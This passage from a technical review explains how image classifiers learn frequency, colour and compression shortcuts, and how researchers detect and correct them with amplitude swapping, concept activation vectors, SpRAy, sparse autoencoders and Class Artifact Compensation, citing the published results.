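| Training of ResNet-18 | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
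|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 |
| AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 |
| Stylized images | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 |

AugMix reduced the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for ships. Training on stylized images weakened both shortcuts but produced a new one for cats, which Wang and colleagues describe as based on shape. The 55% could have another explanation. A heavily filtered image looks unlike anything in the training data, and "Siamese cat" may be this network's default prediction for such images. Comparing the map with random sets of frequencies of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

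The same paper tested whether networks always learn low frequencies first. It used four sets of artificial images in which one class contained waves from a single frequency band, while the other classes had waves from several. The network learned the single-band class first in all four sets, even when that band was the highest. A cue can therefore be easy to learn even if it isn't a broad tint or a change in brightness. Wang and colleagues also compared the average amplitudes of the classes at each frequency, which a developer can do before training any network. Zebras had more amplitude than most other classes at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds had less at almost all frequencies.

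Removing frequencies one at a time can miss shortcuts that involve several. If two frequencies carry the same information, deleting either one changes little, and both seem unimportant. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore test whole sets:

1. Divide the spectrum into large patches and draw hundreds of random sets, each containing 60% of the patches.
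2. Filter training images with each set and measure the loss for every class.
3. For each class, keep the sets with the lowest loss, divide them into smaller patches and repeat.

After six rounds, $0.6^6 \approx 5\%$ of the spectrum remains. On ImageNet-10, a ResNet-18 recognized 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen from only the frequencies the new search found, compared with 8% and 2% from those the old search found. The new search takes about 220 hours to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the old one.

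The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes each network could recognize from about 5% of the spectrum, at three levels of success. CCT is a compact vision transformer that also uses convolutions.

| Network | Over 10% of images | Over 50% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| Vision transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

By this measure, weak frequency shortcuts are common and very strong ones are rare. ResNet-18 had only one very strong case, "window screen". The network recognized 66% of the ordinary images and 94% of the filtered ones, which kept only 5% of the spectrum, so the other 95% made its answers worse.

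### When such shortcuts help on new data

The 2025 paper compares classes that have frequency shortcuts with classes that don't. The shortcut classes had higher accuracy on ImageNet, on a newer test set collected in the same way, on images with noise, blur or weather effects, and under small adversarial changes designed to mislead the network. They had lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and toys, and similar accuracy on sketches. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the shortcuts are textures, which survive noise and small adversarial changes but are lost when an artist redraws the object.

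Accuracy may instead be higher because the classes that a network can recognize from 5% of the spectrum are easy. That wouldn't explain why the order reverses for cartoons and paintings, so the result on those images is better evidence that the frequencies matter.

CCT had the most shortcut classes but also did better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images (57.7% against 48.9%), although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequency shortcuts do little harm if the network also learns other features. This remains a conjecture because the comparison covers only two networks, which differ in many other ways.

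The 2023 paper tested transfer to related classes, using ten classes of images in seven styles such as cartoon and sculpture. ResNet-18 classified 43% of fishing vessels as container ships, compared with an average of 37% for such pairs, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to a texture that both kinds of ship share. The network classified only 3% of horses as zebras, which they count as a failure to learn the animal's shape, although stripes are a sensible way to tell the two apart. The fishing vessels illustrate a more worrying possibility, that a network can seem to generalize well because the new test set contains the same shortcut.

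### Swapping and mixing amplitudes

When the developer doesn't know which frequencies to delete, an alternative is to randomize amplitudes and keep the phases. Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, introduced a version of this for street scenes. They had labeled images from a video game and unlabeled photographs of real streets, and wanted a network that labels every pixel of the photographs as road, car, person and so on. To give a game image $s$ the look of a photograph $t$, they

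1. transform both images,
2. replace the low-frequency amplitudes of $s$ with those of $t$,
3. keep the remaining amplitudes and all the phases of $s$, and
4. transform the result back into an image.

As a formula, with a mask $M_\beta$ that is 1 for the lowest frequencies and 0 elsewhere,

$$x^{s\to t} = \mathcal F^{-1}\big(M_\beta A_t + (1-M_\beta)A_s,\; P_s\big).$$

The mask covers the frequencies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ times the image size in each direction, which is about 3% of the coefficients for $\beta = 0.09$. Larger values bring the image closer to the photograph but add visible artifacts, so Yang and Soatto kept $\beta$ at or below 0.15. Networks trained with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 performed similarly. The network with $\beta = 0.09$ beat CyCADA, which has to train a separate network to translate the images, by 4.54%.

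The swapped region always includes frequency zero, so each color channel's average, and with it any uniform tint, comes from the other image. Swapping all the amplitudes also transfers each channel's standard deviation, because the variance is the sum of the squared amplitudes at all nonzero frequencies, divided by $(MN)^2$. A full swap therefore matches the same two statistics as Reinhard's stain normalization. But Reinhard's method only shifts and rescales each channel, so it keeps the relative strengths of the image's own frequency components, while a full swap replaces them. A partial swap does not remove a fine scanner ripple.

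Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, mix the amplitudes of two training images instead:

$$\hat A(x) = (1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,A(x'),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and $\eta$. The new image keeps the phase and label of $x$. Their full method, FACT, trains on both the original and the mixed image. It also penalizes differences between the predictions for the two, using as a reference a slowly updated copy of the network.

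The table shows the accuracy of these methods on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Each network was trained on three of the four types of image and tested on the fourth.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Photographs | Sketches | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.9% | 69.5% | 79.9% |
| Low-frequency swap | 93.9% | 77.3% | 82.3% |
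| Full swap | 94.5% | 77.1% | 82.8% |
| Mixing | 95.6% | 77.4% | 83.4% |
| FACT | 95.2% | 79.2% | 84.5% |

Xu and colleagues think that a full swap may be too aggressive for the network to learn from. However, mixing can be too weak to remove a cue that predicts the label, as it can in MixStyle. With $\eta = 0.2$, the setting they used for another dataset, an artifact with amplitude 0 in one class and 1 in the other still identifies the class of every image. The two classes' amplitudes overlap only when $\eta$ exceeds 0.5. A full swap with a randomly chosen partner makes the artifact's amplitude independent of the label if the classes are equally large. PACS has no planted shortcut, so the ranking in the table doesn't show which method would remove one better.

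*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that replaces all of an image's amplitudes. In the paired version, the new amplitudes come from another image in the batch, and in the single version, they come from a differently altered copy of the same image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, one network's error fell from 30.8% with ordinary training to 21.5% with the paired version, 14.8% with the single version and 11.5% with both. The single version did better on this test, but it is the worse choice against a shortcut because both copies of the image contain the artifact unless one of the alterations removes it, so the artifact still predicts the label.

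### Is phase content and amplitude style?

These methods assume that phase carries the content of an image and amplitude only its style. Chen and colleagues support this with an image that combines the phase of a revolver with the amplitude of a jigsaw puzzle. People still see a revolver, but a convolutional network classified it as a jigsaw puzzle. If the task is to recognize what people recognize, training the network on such images with the label "revolver" brings it closer to doing so.

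Xu and colleagues tested the assumption more systematically by training networks on phase-only images, which have constant amplitude, and on amplitude-only images, which have constant phase. They trained each network on one type of PACS image and tested it on all four, giving 16 combinations. Compared with training on the original images, training on phase-only images improved accuracy in 11 combinations, by up to 21.3 percentage points, while training on amplitude-only images lowered it in 15. The phase-only images resembled edge drawings, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the output of a standard edge filter. This is partly because natural images have much weaker amplitudes at high frequencies, so making all amplitudes equal strengthens fine detail.

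But amplitude also carries information about content. Without phase, a network trained and tested on photographs lost 14.0 points. PACS has seven classes, so unless the original network was hardly better than guessing, the network without phase still recognized many objects from amplitude alone. Networks trained on phase-only paintings or cartoons also did 5.4 and 11.5 points worse on photographs, respectively, and Xu and colleagues suggest that recognizing photographs may require amplitude. This is why FACT perturbs amplitudes instead of removing them.

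In the eight-pixel row, a single speck has the same amplitudes wherever it lies, and only the phases depend on its position. Two equal specks double the amplitude at frequency zero, so the amplitudes partly encode the number of specks. Swapping amplitudes could therefore harm performance on a task that depends on how many cell nuclei a tissue section contains.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because an artifact can leave a trace in the phase. Suppose every image of one class has the alternating stripe in the same position. The stripe's contribution of $+4$ outweighs the ordinary content at that frequency, so the coefficient is always positive in this class. In the other class, it is positive half the time. A full amplitude swap randomizes the size of the coefficient but keeps its sign, which is its phase. A network that assigns images with a positive coefficient to the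 first class and the rest to the second is still right 75% of the time. If the stripe shifted by one pixel at random, the sign would be unrelated to the class and the swap would work. Before swapping amplitudes to remove a scanner's ripple, a developer should therefore check whether the ripple always falls in the same place.

The brightened hand radiographs are a more favorable case. Brightening multiplied every pixel value by 0.7 and added a constant. Apart from rounding, this changes only the amplitudes, so a full swap would remove the whole cue. It would also remove any evidence of bone age in the amplitudes, such as the overall contrast between bone and background.

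### Training on another class's frequencies

Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, use the dominant frequency maps for correction. During training, their program picks a share of the images at random and filters each with the map of a different class:

$$\hat x^{\,i} = \mathcal F^{-1}\big[\mathcal F[x^{\,i}]\odot \text{DFM}^{\,k}\big], \qquad i \ne k .$$

A picture of a cat might be filtered to keep only the frequencies that an earlier network used for ships, but still be labeled "cat". The new network then has to use these frequencies for cats too, which makes them less specific to ships. No one has to recognize the cue, but the maps may also include valid features, which the method treats the same way.

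With half of the CIFAR-10 images filtered this way, a ResNet-18's accuracy stayed at 92.1% on ordinary test images and rose from 77.5% to 81.4% on corrupted ones. The maps came from the test images, so the results could be slightly optimistic. The experiments measured robustness to corruption and adversarial changes, but they didn't test whether the network had stopped relying on the original frequencies.

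The method may not work against an artifact like the alternating stripe. Filtering a cat image with the ship map keeps the stripe's frequency, but the cat image has little amplitude there. The network learns that a nearly blank image can be a cat, but a strong stripe still predicts "ship". An amplitude swap would put the stripe into some of the cat images, which would break the correlation.

The results for different kinds of corruption also suggest a trade-off. The table gives errors relative to an ordinary ResNet-18, whose error is set to 100.

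| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFM-X | 78.0 | 94.6 | 84.8 |
| AugMix | 62.0 | 86.2 | 75.2 |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 50.8 | 91.0 | 79.6 |
| AutoAugment | 72.8 | 85.4 | 63.8 |
| AutoAugment and DFM-X | 61.8 | 89.0 | 68.6 |

Adding DFM-X to either of the other methods reduced errors on noisy images but increased them on blurred images and on those with fog, frost or similar effects. Wang and colleagues explain the weak result for blur by citing *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), which reports that blur mostly affects middle and high frequencies, whereas many kinds of noise affect the whole spectrum fairly evenly. More generally, a network that ignores fine detail should tolerate noise and blur better, but it depends more on the broad variations that fog and changes in contrast disturb.

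### Anomaly detectors and fine detail

A network can depend on the wrong frequencies even when no cue predicts a label. An anomaly detector learns what normal images look like and flags those that differ, such as pictures of damaged factory products. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, found that such detectors often reach correct results using the wrong features. They attribute this less to the data than to the models' structure, which prevents them from detecting the relevant features no matter how many images they receive. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports similar problems in other models that learn without labels, and warns that many applications are built on such models.

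A simple detector illustrates how the structure can cause this. Suppose it measures the squared distance between a new image and the closest normal one. A property of the Fourier transform, Parseval's theorem, gives

$$\sum_n (x_n - x'_n)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u |F(u)-F'(u)|^2 ,$$

so every frequency counts equally, whether or not it has anything to do with damage. On the eight-pixel row, the harmless stripe has a squared distance of $8 \times 0.5^2 = 2$, while a scratch one pixel wide and of height 1 has a distance of 1. The detector treats the stripe as the more serious defect.

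Blurring can correct this. If each pixel becomes half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's, the stripe disappears because the neighbors cancel the pixel. The scratch spreads over three pixels with heights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and its squared distance falls to 0.375. The detector now responds only to the scratch, but less strongly, so it might miss a faint one. Kauffmann and colleagues instead propose combining several types of detector so that their structural weaknesses cancel out.

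### Compression in detectors of generated images

Detectors that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images can learn to recognize file formats. JPEG compression splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of cosine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 10, a strength of 23 becomes 20 and a strength of 4 becomes 0. The steps are usually larger for finer waves. The rounding leaves a trace across the whole picture, including faint edges between the blocks.

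*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) points out that in some datasets all the real images are JPEG files, while the generated ones are in lossless formats. A detector can score well on these datasets by detecting JPEG compression. In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used dataset, learn from compression and image size. Removing both biases made the detectors substantially more robust to JPEG compression and significantly changed how well they recognized images from generators they had not trained on.

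Image size matters for a similar reason. Enlarging a small image cannot restore detail that the original lacked, so the enlarged image has unusually little amplitude at high frequencies. If a program resizes real and generated images by different factors to fit the network's input, their spectra will differ even when they show the same scene.

One way to correct a JPEG shortcut is to give real and generated images the same compression trace instead of removing it. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes a modified version of GenImage, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, in which the generated images have a JPEG quality close to that of the real ones. Compressing every image again would be less effective, because the real images would then have been compressed twice and the generated ones only once. The paper also tests detectors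 on Synthbuster, which stores both classes without compression, so a detector cannot score well there by recognizing JPEG files.

### Patterns that someone planted

People sometimes add faint patterns, called data poisons, to their images so that a model trained on those images will learn badly. These patterns can cover every pixel. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studies poisons against textual inversion, a method for teaching an image generator a new object from a few pictures. Compressing the poisoned images as JPEG files is a known defense, and the paper examines why it works.

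Before compression, the poison's changes to the pixel values formed two separate peaks. After JPEG compression at a quality setting of 25, the remaining differences from the clean images formed a single bell-shaped peak in a test with 50 images. According to the paper, compression replaces the optimized pattern with essentially random errors. Inside the generator, the frequency spectrum of the compressed images also moved closer to that of clean ones. These results concern an image generator, but JPEG's rounding affects a weak, fine pattern in a classifier's training images in the same way.

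Converting images to grayscale can remove a different kind of planted pattern, one whose changes to the color channels cancel out. If a pattern adds 10 to the red value of a pixel and subtracts 5.1 from the green value, the usual weights give a change in gray level of $0.299 \times 10 - 0.587 \times 5.1 \approx 0$. A pattern that changes all three channels equally survives this conversion, but JPEG compression can still remove it if it is faint and fine. A gradual change in brightness from one side of the image to the other can survive both, because its energy lies at low frequencies, which compression alters least and which hold much of the image's own content.

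## How is the direction of an artifact found inside a network?

Randomizing a tint or filtering out a ripple requires a formula for the cue. A developer without one may still be able to sort images by whether they contain the artifact. The sorted images can be enough to find the artifact in the network's activations, where it may appear as a single direction that a correction can suppress.

### From many pixels to one direction

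Taking the average or maximum of a convolutional channel's responses over the whole image gives a single number that doesn't indicate where the responses occurred. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for mean brightness and one for the contrast $x_1 - x_2$ from the four-pixel example. Brightening every pixel by $t$ raises the first channel by $t$ and leaves the second unchanged. Although the cue covers all four pixels, it moves every image in the same direction in latent space, $(1, 0)$.

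If a layer computes $a = Wx$, adding a pattern $c$ to the image $x$ adds $Wc$ to the activations. This vector is the same for every image, however many pixels $c$ covers.

Real layers aren't linear, and many artifacts do more than add a fixed pattern. The formula that brightened the hand radiographs also shrinks all differences between pixels to 70% of their original size. In (mean, contrast) coordinates, an image with a mean of 100 and a contrast of 20 moves by $(46.5, -6)$, and one with the same mean and a contrast of −20 moves by $(46.5, 6)$. A single vector can only represent the average of these shifts, $(46.5, 0)$.

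To estimate this average, the developer needs one yes-or-no label per image, because the method compares two sets of images and doesn't require marking regions within them. Dreyer and colleagues say this is why such vectors can describe color shifts and traces of imaging equipment that overlap with useful features.

The developer could also look for a single neuron that responds to the artifact. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues point out that several neurons may respond to the same thing, and that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A direction can combine all the neurons in a layer, each with its own weight. When they used both approaches to pick out images with artifacts, directions generally did better than the best single neuron.

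### Classifier weights and patterns

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 to test whether a network is sensitive to a concept that people understand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes training a linear classifier on activations at a chosen layer to distinguish images with a property, such as stripes, from images without it. The classifier's weight vector is the CAV.

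Let $a_i$ be the activations for image $i$, and let $q_i$ be 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 otherwise. Ridge regression, one way to train the classifier, finds the vector $h$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \big(q_i - h\cdot a_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert^2 .$$

Support vector machines, which look for a wide gap between the two sets, are a more common choice.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a different CAV based on work in neuroimaging. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label. The solution, which they call a pattern, is

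$$h = \frac{\text{cov}(a, q)}{\text{var}(q)},$$

computed separately for each coordinate of $a$. With yes-or-no labels, this is simply the average activation of the images with the artifact minus the average of those without it.

The two vectors can point in quite different directions. Suppose a layer has two channels and

$$a = q\,(1, 0) + n\,(1, 1),$$

where $n$ is random and independent of $q$. The first channel responds to the artifact and to something else, perhaps the amount of tissue in the picture. The second responds only to the tissue. Adding the artifact to an image moves its activations along $(1, 0)$, so this is the true direction.

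The best classifier points along $(1, -1)$, because $a_1 - a_2 = (q + n) - n = q$ gives the label without error. The second channel contains no trace of the artifact, but it gets a negative weight because subtracting it cancels the noise. As a result, the classifier points 45° away from the true direction, with a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$. The pattern formula gives exactly the true direction, $(1, 0)$, because the covariance of $q$ is $\text{var}(q)$ with the first channel and 0 with the second.

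Pahde and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which they rotated the noise. The classifier's vector turned away from it, while the pattern stayed on the true direction. They saw a similar difference in a network trained on images of skin lesions, some with an inserted timestamp. The pattern's largest weights were on neurons that responded to the timestamp, but some of the classifier's were on neurons that responded to other things.

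Differences in scale between channels also distort a classifier's vector. If the channel with the artifact has values 1,000 times larger than the others, the classifier needs only a tiny weight there to use it, so its vector turns away from the artifact's direction. The pattern's entry for that channel grows by the same factor as the channel's values. Rescaling all channels to a similar size would reduce the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute CAVs commonly skip this step.

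The classifier is better for detecting whether an image contains the artifact. In the example, projecting the activations onto $(1, -1)$ gives exactly $q$, while projecting them onto $(1, 0)$ gives $q + n$, so a clean image with a lot of tissue could score higher than one with the artifact.

### Measuring the alignment

When researchers insert the artifact themselves, they can compare a CAV with the change in activations that the artifact causes. They measure this change by running the same image through the network with and without the artifact and subtracting the activations. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the brightened radiographs, the hidden text message in skin images, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. In a VGG-16, a convolutional network, the cosine similarity between the pattern and the average change was over 0.9 (an angle of less than 26°). For support vector machines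 and ridge, lasso and logistic regression, it was below 0.6 (an angle of more than 53°).

The measure somewhat favors the pattern. If the images with the artifact are otherwise like those without it, the difference between the two averages estimates the same quantity as the average change, so the pattern is almost guaranteed a high score with enough images. The size of the classifiers' shortfall is more informative, since most earlier work relied on classifiers.

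Similarity to the change in individual images was generally lower, though the pattern often scored twice as high as the alternatives. Some images hardly change, for example when a black timestamp is placed on a dark background.

Pahde and colleagues extended the test to all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. They used timestamps on 1% of melanoma images, raised brightness in 20% of the radiographs of one age group, and computer-generated birds whose species depends on a single body part. The pattern was significantly closer to the true direction at every layer of all three networks, although the classifier separated the two sets of images better. Rescaling the activations brought the classifier closer to the true direction, but not as close as the pattern.

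They also report that patterns tolerate smaller image sets and labeling errors better. Averaging is part of the reason. If a random tenth of the images in each set belong in the other, the difference between the averages shrinks to $0.9 - 0.1 = 80\%$ of its length but keeps its direction.

A developer who cannot insert the artifact might check a CAV by its heatmap, which shows the pixels that contribute to the projection $h \cdot a$. The heatmap is weak evidence, because Dreyer and colleagues saw no clear difference between the heatmaps of the pattern and those of two of the poorly aligned alternatives for the brightness change and the hidden message.

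### Choosing the images and the layer

The two sets of images should differ in the artifact and as little else as possible. A shortcut makes this difficult, because the artifact mostly appears in one class. In the two-hospital data, for example, suppose 98% of the purple images and 2% of the pink ones show cancer. Let $q$ be 1 for purple, and let $n$ in the example above be 1 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, so that $(1, 1)$ is the direction of the disease. The difference between the purple and pink averages is then

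$$(1, 0) + (0.98 - 0.02)\,(1, 1) = (1.96,\ 0.96).$$

This vector still has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the true direction, but about 59% of its length comes from the disease. Suppressing it would also remove evidence needed for the diagnosis.

If all the images come from one class, $n$ is the same in both sets and the difference is $(1, 0)$ again. Anders and colleagues define the artifact's direction this way in a simplified example, subtracting the average of a class's clean images from the average of its images with the artifact. However, one of the two sets may be small, since only 2% of the cancer images are pink. Including equal numbers of cancerous and healthy images in each set would also cancel the disease's effect on the difference, but this requires enough images from both rare groups.

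The developer also has to choose a layer. *Navigating Neural Space* states as a general rule that networks represent simple features, such as colors and edges, in earlier layers and more complex ones, such as a band-aid, closer to the output. By this rule, the developer would look for a tint in an earlier layer than for an object. But Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer for all their artifacts, including brightness, because it is the most likely to represent different features separately.

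The best layer varies. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, CAVs from layers near the output could pick out chest X-rays with pacemakers, but those from early layers failed. The best layer for picking out images was also not always the best for locating the artifact within them. A developer can fit a CAV at every layer and test how well each separates held-out labeled images. However, a high score only shows that the layer encodes the artifact. As the example with $(1, -1)$ shows, a poorly aligned vector can still achieve perfect separation.

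### Cues that are never absent

Every stained slide has some color, whereas a radiograph may or may not have been brightened. If a developer labels purple images 1 and pink images 0, the CAV points from pink to purple. Swapping the labels reverses the vector but leaves it on the same line, so either choice identifies the same cue. But neither tint is "clean", so a correction that moves images to a neutral value has to choose that value arbitrarily.

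One yes-or-no label is not enough for more than two hospitals. Suppose the average activations for three hospitals are $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Comparing the first hospital with the other two combined gives the direction $(1, 1)$. The second and third hospitals have the same value along this direction, so suppressing it leaves them as easy to tell apart as before. For $k$ hospitals, we may need up to $k - 1$ directions.

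The pattern formula also works with numbers as labels. If $q$ is the measured amount of dye in each image, each entry of $h$ is the average change in a channel per unit of dye. This works best if the activations change roughly in proportion to the dye. Hue needs two labels, such as the sine and cosine of its angle, because 350° and 10° are almost the same red but far apart as numbers. *Navigating Neural Space* uses only yes-or-no labels in its experiments and leaves other kinds to future research.

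### Finding the images when nobody knows the artifact

All of this assumes that someone has already noticed the cue. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, looks for unknown cues by grouping attribution maps. If a network classifies some images of a class by an artifact and the rest by valid features, their maps should differ. The version that Anders and colleagues developed for large datasets works on one class at a time:

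1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the class.
2. Connect each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. Use these connections to give each image a few coordinates, so that images with similar maps lie close together.
4. Divide the images into clusters and calculate how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread within them.
5. Have a person inspect the clusters, starting with the classes where this separability score is highest.

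The images in a suspicious cluster then supply the labels for a CAV.

Anders and colleagues tested the method on a color shortcut with ten versions of MNIST. In each version, 20% of the images of one digit had a distinctive color and all other images stayed white. They trained a network on each version, then painted every validation digit in that color to measure how much the network relied on it.

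SpRAy gave high separability scores for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, accuracy was below 30% on painted digits and 98 to 99% on clean ones, so those networks had learned the shortcut. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned it. But SpRAy missed the shortcut for 8. Its separability score was close to zero, yet the network often misclassified painted digits as 8. A low score therefore doesn't show that a class is free of shortcuts, and Anders and colleagues found the same on ImageNet.

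A high score doesn't prove a shortcut either. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained valid examples, and the third contained bare male torsos.

Two conditions made the color cue easier to find in the MNIST test. The researchers kept the attributions for red, green and blue separate instead of adding them up, a common practice that can hide a color cue. Most images of the affected digit were also white, so the colored ones could form their own cluster. If every image of a digit had the same color, as in Rieger and colleagues' colored digits, clustering within the class could not separate images by color.

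According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, SpRAy on pixel maps is limited to artifacts that appear in similar places across images. Grouping images by the contributions of a layer's channels avoids much of this problem. In a melanoma network, pixel maps revealed the black circle that some microscopes leave around the image, but images with rulers were scattered across the plot. The ruler images formed a cluster only when Pahde and colleagues used the channels' contributions.

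They also grouped the channels themselves, putting together those that contribute to the same images. In the melanoma network, one unusual group responded to a bluish tint. A dermatologist would have to judge whether this is a shortcut, since some melanomas do have a bluish veil. The same approach did not clearly show an artificial increase in brightness in chest X-rays, although SpRAy detected it easily.

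### From a few labels to many

A cluster may contain only some of the images with the artifact. Pahde and colleagues use a first, rough CAV to find the rest. They fit it to the images from the cluster and calculate a score for every other image,

$$s = h\cdot a .$$

A person then checks the highest-scoring images that have no label or are labeled clean, and corrects the mistakes. With the corrected labels, the program fits a new CAV, and the process repeats. Tests of this step used a support vector machine because the scores only need to detect the artifact.

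For rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays, the highest-scoring images labeled as clean actually contained the artifact, so the person only has to check the top of the list, not the whole dataset. However, the program can only suggest images that resemble those it started with. If the first cluster contains only purple slides, an unusually yellow slide from a third laboratory could score too low for the person to ever see it.

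### Directions without cue labels

Other methods first split the activations into directions, then look for the artifact among them. Pahde and colleagues see two drawbacks. Someone still has to identify which directions represent the artifact, and there may be none, because the split follows statistical regularities in the activations.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, automate the choice using only ordinary class labels. They cut images into patches and use non-negative matrix factorization to describe each patch's activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors, with no negative weights. They then use the network's mistakes to find the vectors that represent shortcuts. Suppose a network classifies a red 4 as a 1 because most of the 1s in its training data were red. They change the activations in the direction that most reduces the error and check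 which vectors disappear from the sum. They do the same for a 1 that the network missed because it was another color, but check which vectors appear. A vector scores high if correcting wrongly predicted 1s tends to remove it and correcting missed 1s tends to add it.

Vitry and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which the cue agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. In Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the high-scoring vectors mostly represented the background. Removing them from the activations raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random vectors did not help. In celebrity portraits, where gender was the shortcut for blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, although no vector matched gender closely. They explain that gender is spread over several parts of the face, which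 single patches don't capture.

The third dataset contained colored digits. A tint looks much the same in every patch, and the factorization did produce vectors similar to the known color direction, with an average cosine of at least 0.6 across the settings the researchers tried. But removing the high-scoring vectors lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find them. They suspect that these vectors also represented the digits' shapes.

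They found no shortcut vector in any of ten runs for the nines, whose usual color was gray. They suggest that the network treats gray as the default and hardly encodes it. Something similar could happen with stained tissue if a network represents one hospital's tint as normal and the others as departures from it. A method that looks for a vector for each tint would then miss the normal one, but subtracting one hospital's average activations from another's would still give the direction between them.

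A sparse autoencoder is another way to split the activations. This small network converts them into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each number is the output of one unit, which ideally represents a single feature even where the original neurons mix several.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, rank the units by their correlation with the yes-or-no artifact label,

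$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(u, q)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_q},$$

where $u$ is the unit's output. The numerator is the same covariance as in the pattern formula, but dividing by $\sigma_u$ means that a unit with weak outputs can still rank high. They set the top 1% of units to zero before reconstructing the activations. This removes several directions at once, which might suit a cue with more than two states, such as the stain colors of several hospitals.

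The method was tested on skin images in which half of the benign lesions but almost none of the malignant ones appear with a colored bandage. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 for two amounts of labeled data.

| Correction | 25 labels per group | 200 labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| Autoencoder, labels from all four groups | 74.9% | 74.8% |
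| Autoencoder, benign images only | 74.3% | 74.6% |

Fifty benign images, half of them with a bandage, were almost as useful as labels from all four groups. This fits the argument for comparing images within one class. The method was less effective for AlexNet on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 50.3% with 200 labels per group. Retraining on equal numbers of images from each group reached 72.1%.

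Accuracy stayed roughly constant until more than 70% of the units were switched off. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the autoencoder separates the shortcut from the valid features. Since removing many other units makes little difference, good accuracy doesn't show how precisely the ranking identifies the shortcut units. Bandages and backgrounds are both localized cues, and the paper does not test whether an autoencoder can also confine a color cast to a few units.

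## How do the Class Artifact Compensation methods suppress that direction?

Anders and colleagues introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that correct a model by acting on the artifact's direction. Their two original methods replace each image's component along the CAV with a fixed value, so the model head can't use that component to tell classes apart. A later method, Right Reason ClArC, uses a training penalty instead.

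### Replacing one component

Scale the CAV to length 1 and call it $v$. For an image with activations $a$, the number $v^\top a$ is the component along $v$, and $vv^\top a$ is the part of the activations that points in that direction. With the identity matrix $I$, the activations split into two perpendicular parts:

$$a = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top a .$$

ClArC keeps the first part and takes the second from a reference point $z$:

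$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z .$$

Because $v^\top v = 1$, multiplying $h(a)$ by $v^\top$ eliminates the first term and leaves $v^\top h(a) = v^\top z$ for every image.

For example, suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $v^\top z = 0.2$. Images with activations $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ are both mapped to $(0.2, 1)$, so the head can no longer distinguish them.

Dreyer and colleagues write the same operation as $a + \gamma v$, where $\gamma = v^\top(z - a)$ differs between images. In the example, it is −2.8 for the first image and 1.2 for the second. Reversing $v$ has no effect because $vv^\top$ stays the same, but the length of $v$ matters. With $v = (2, 0)$, the first term would multiply the first coordinate by −3 instead of removing it. In one place, Anders and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign before $vv^\top z$, which would set the component to −0.2 instead of 0.2.

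### Clean value or artifact value

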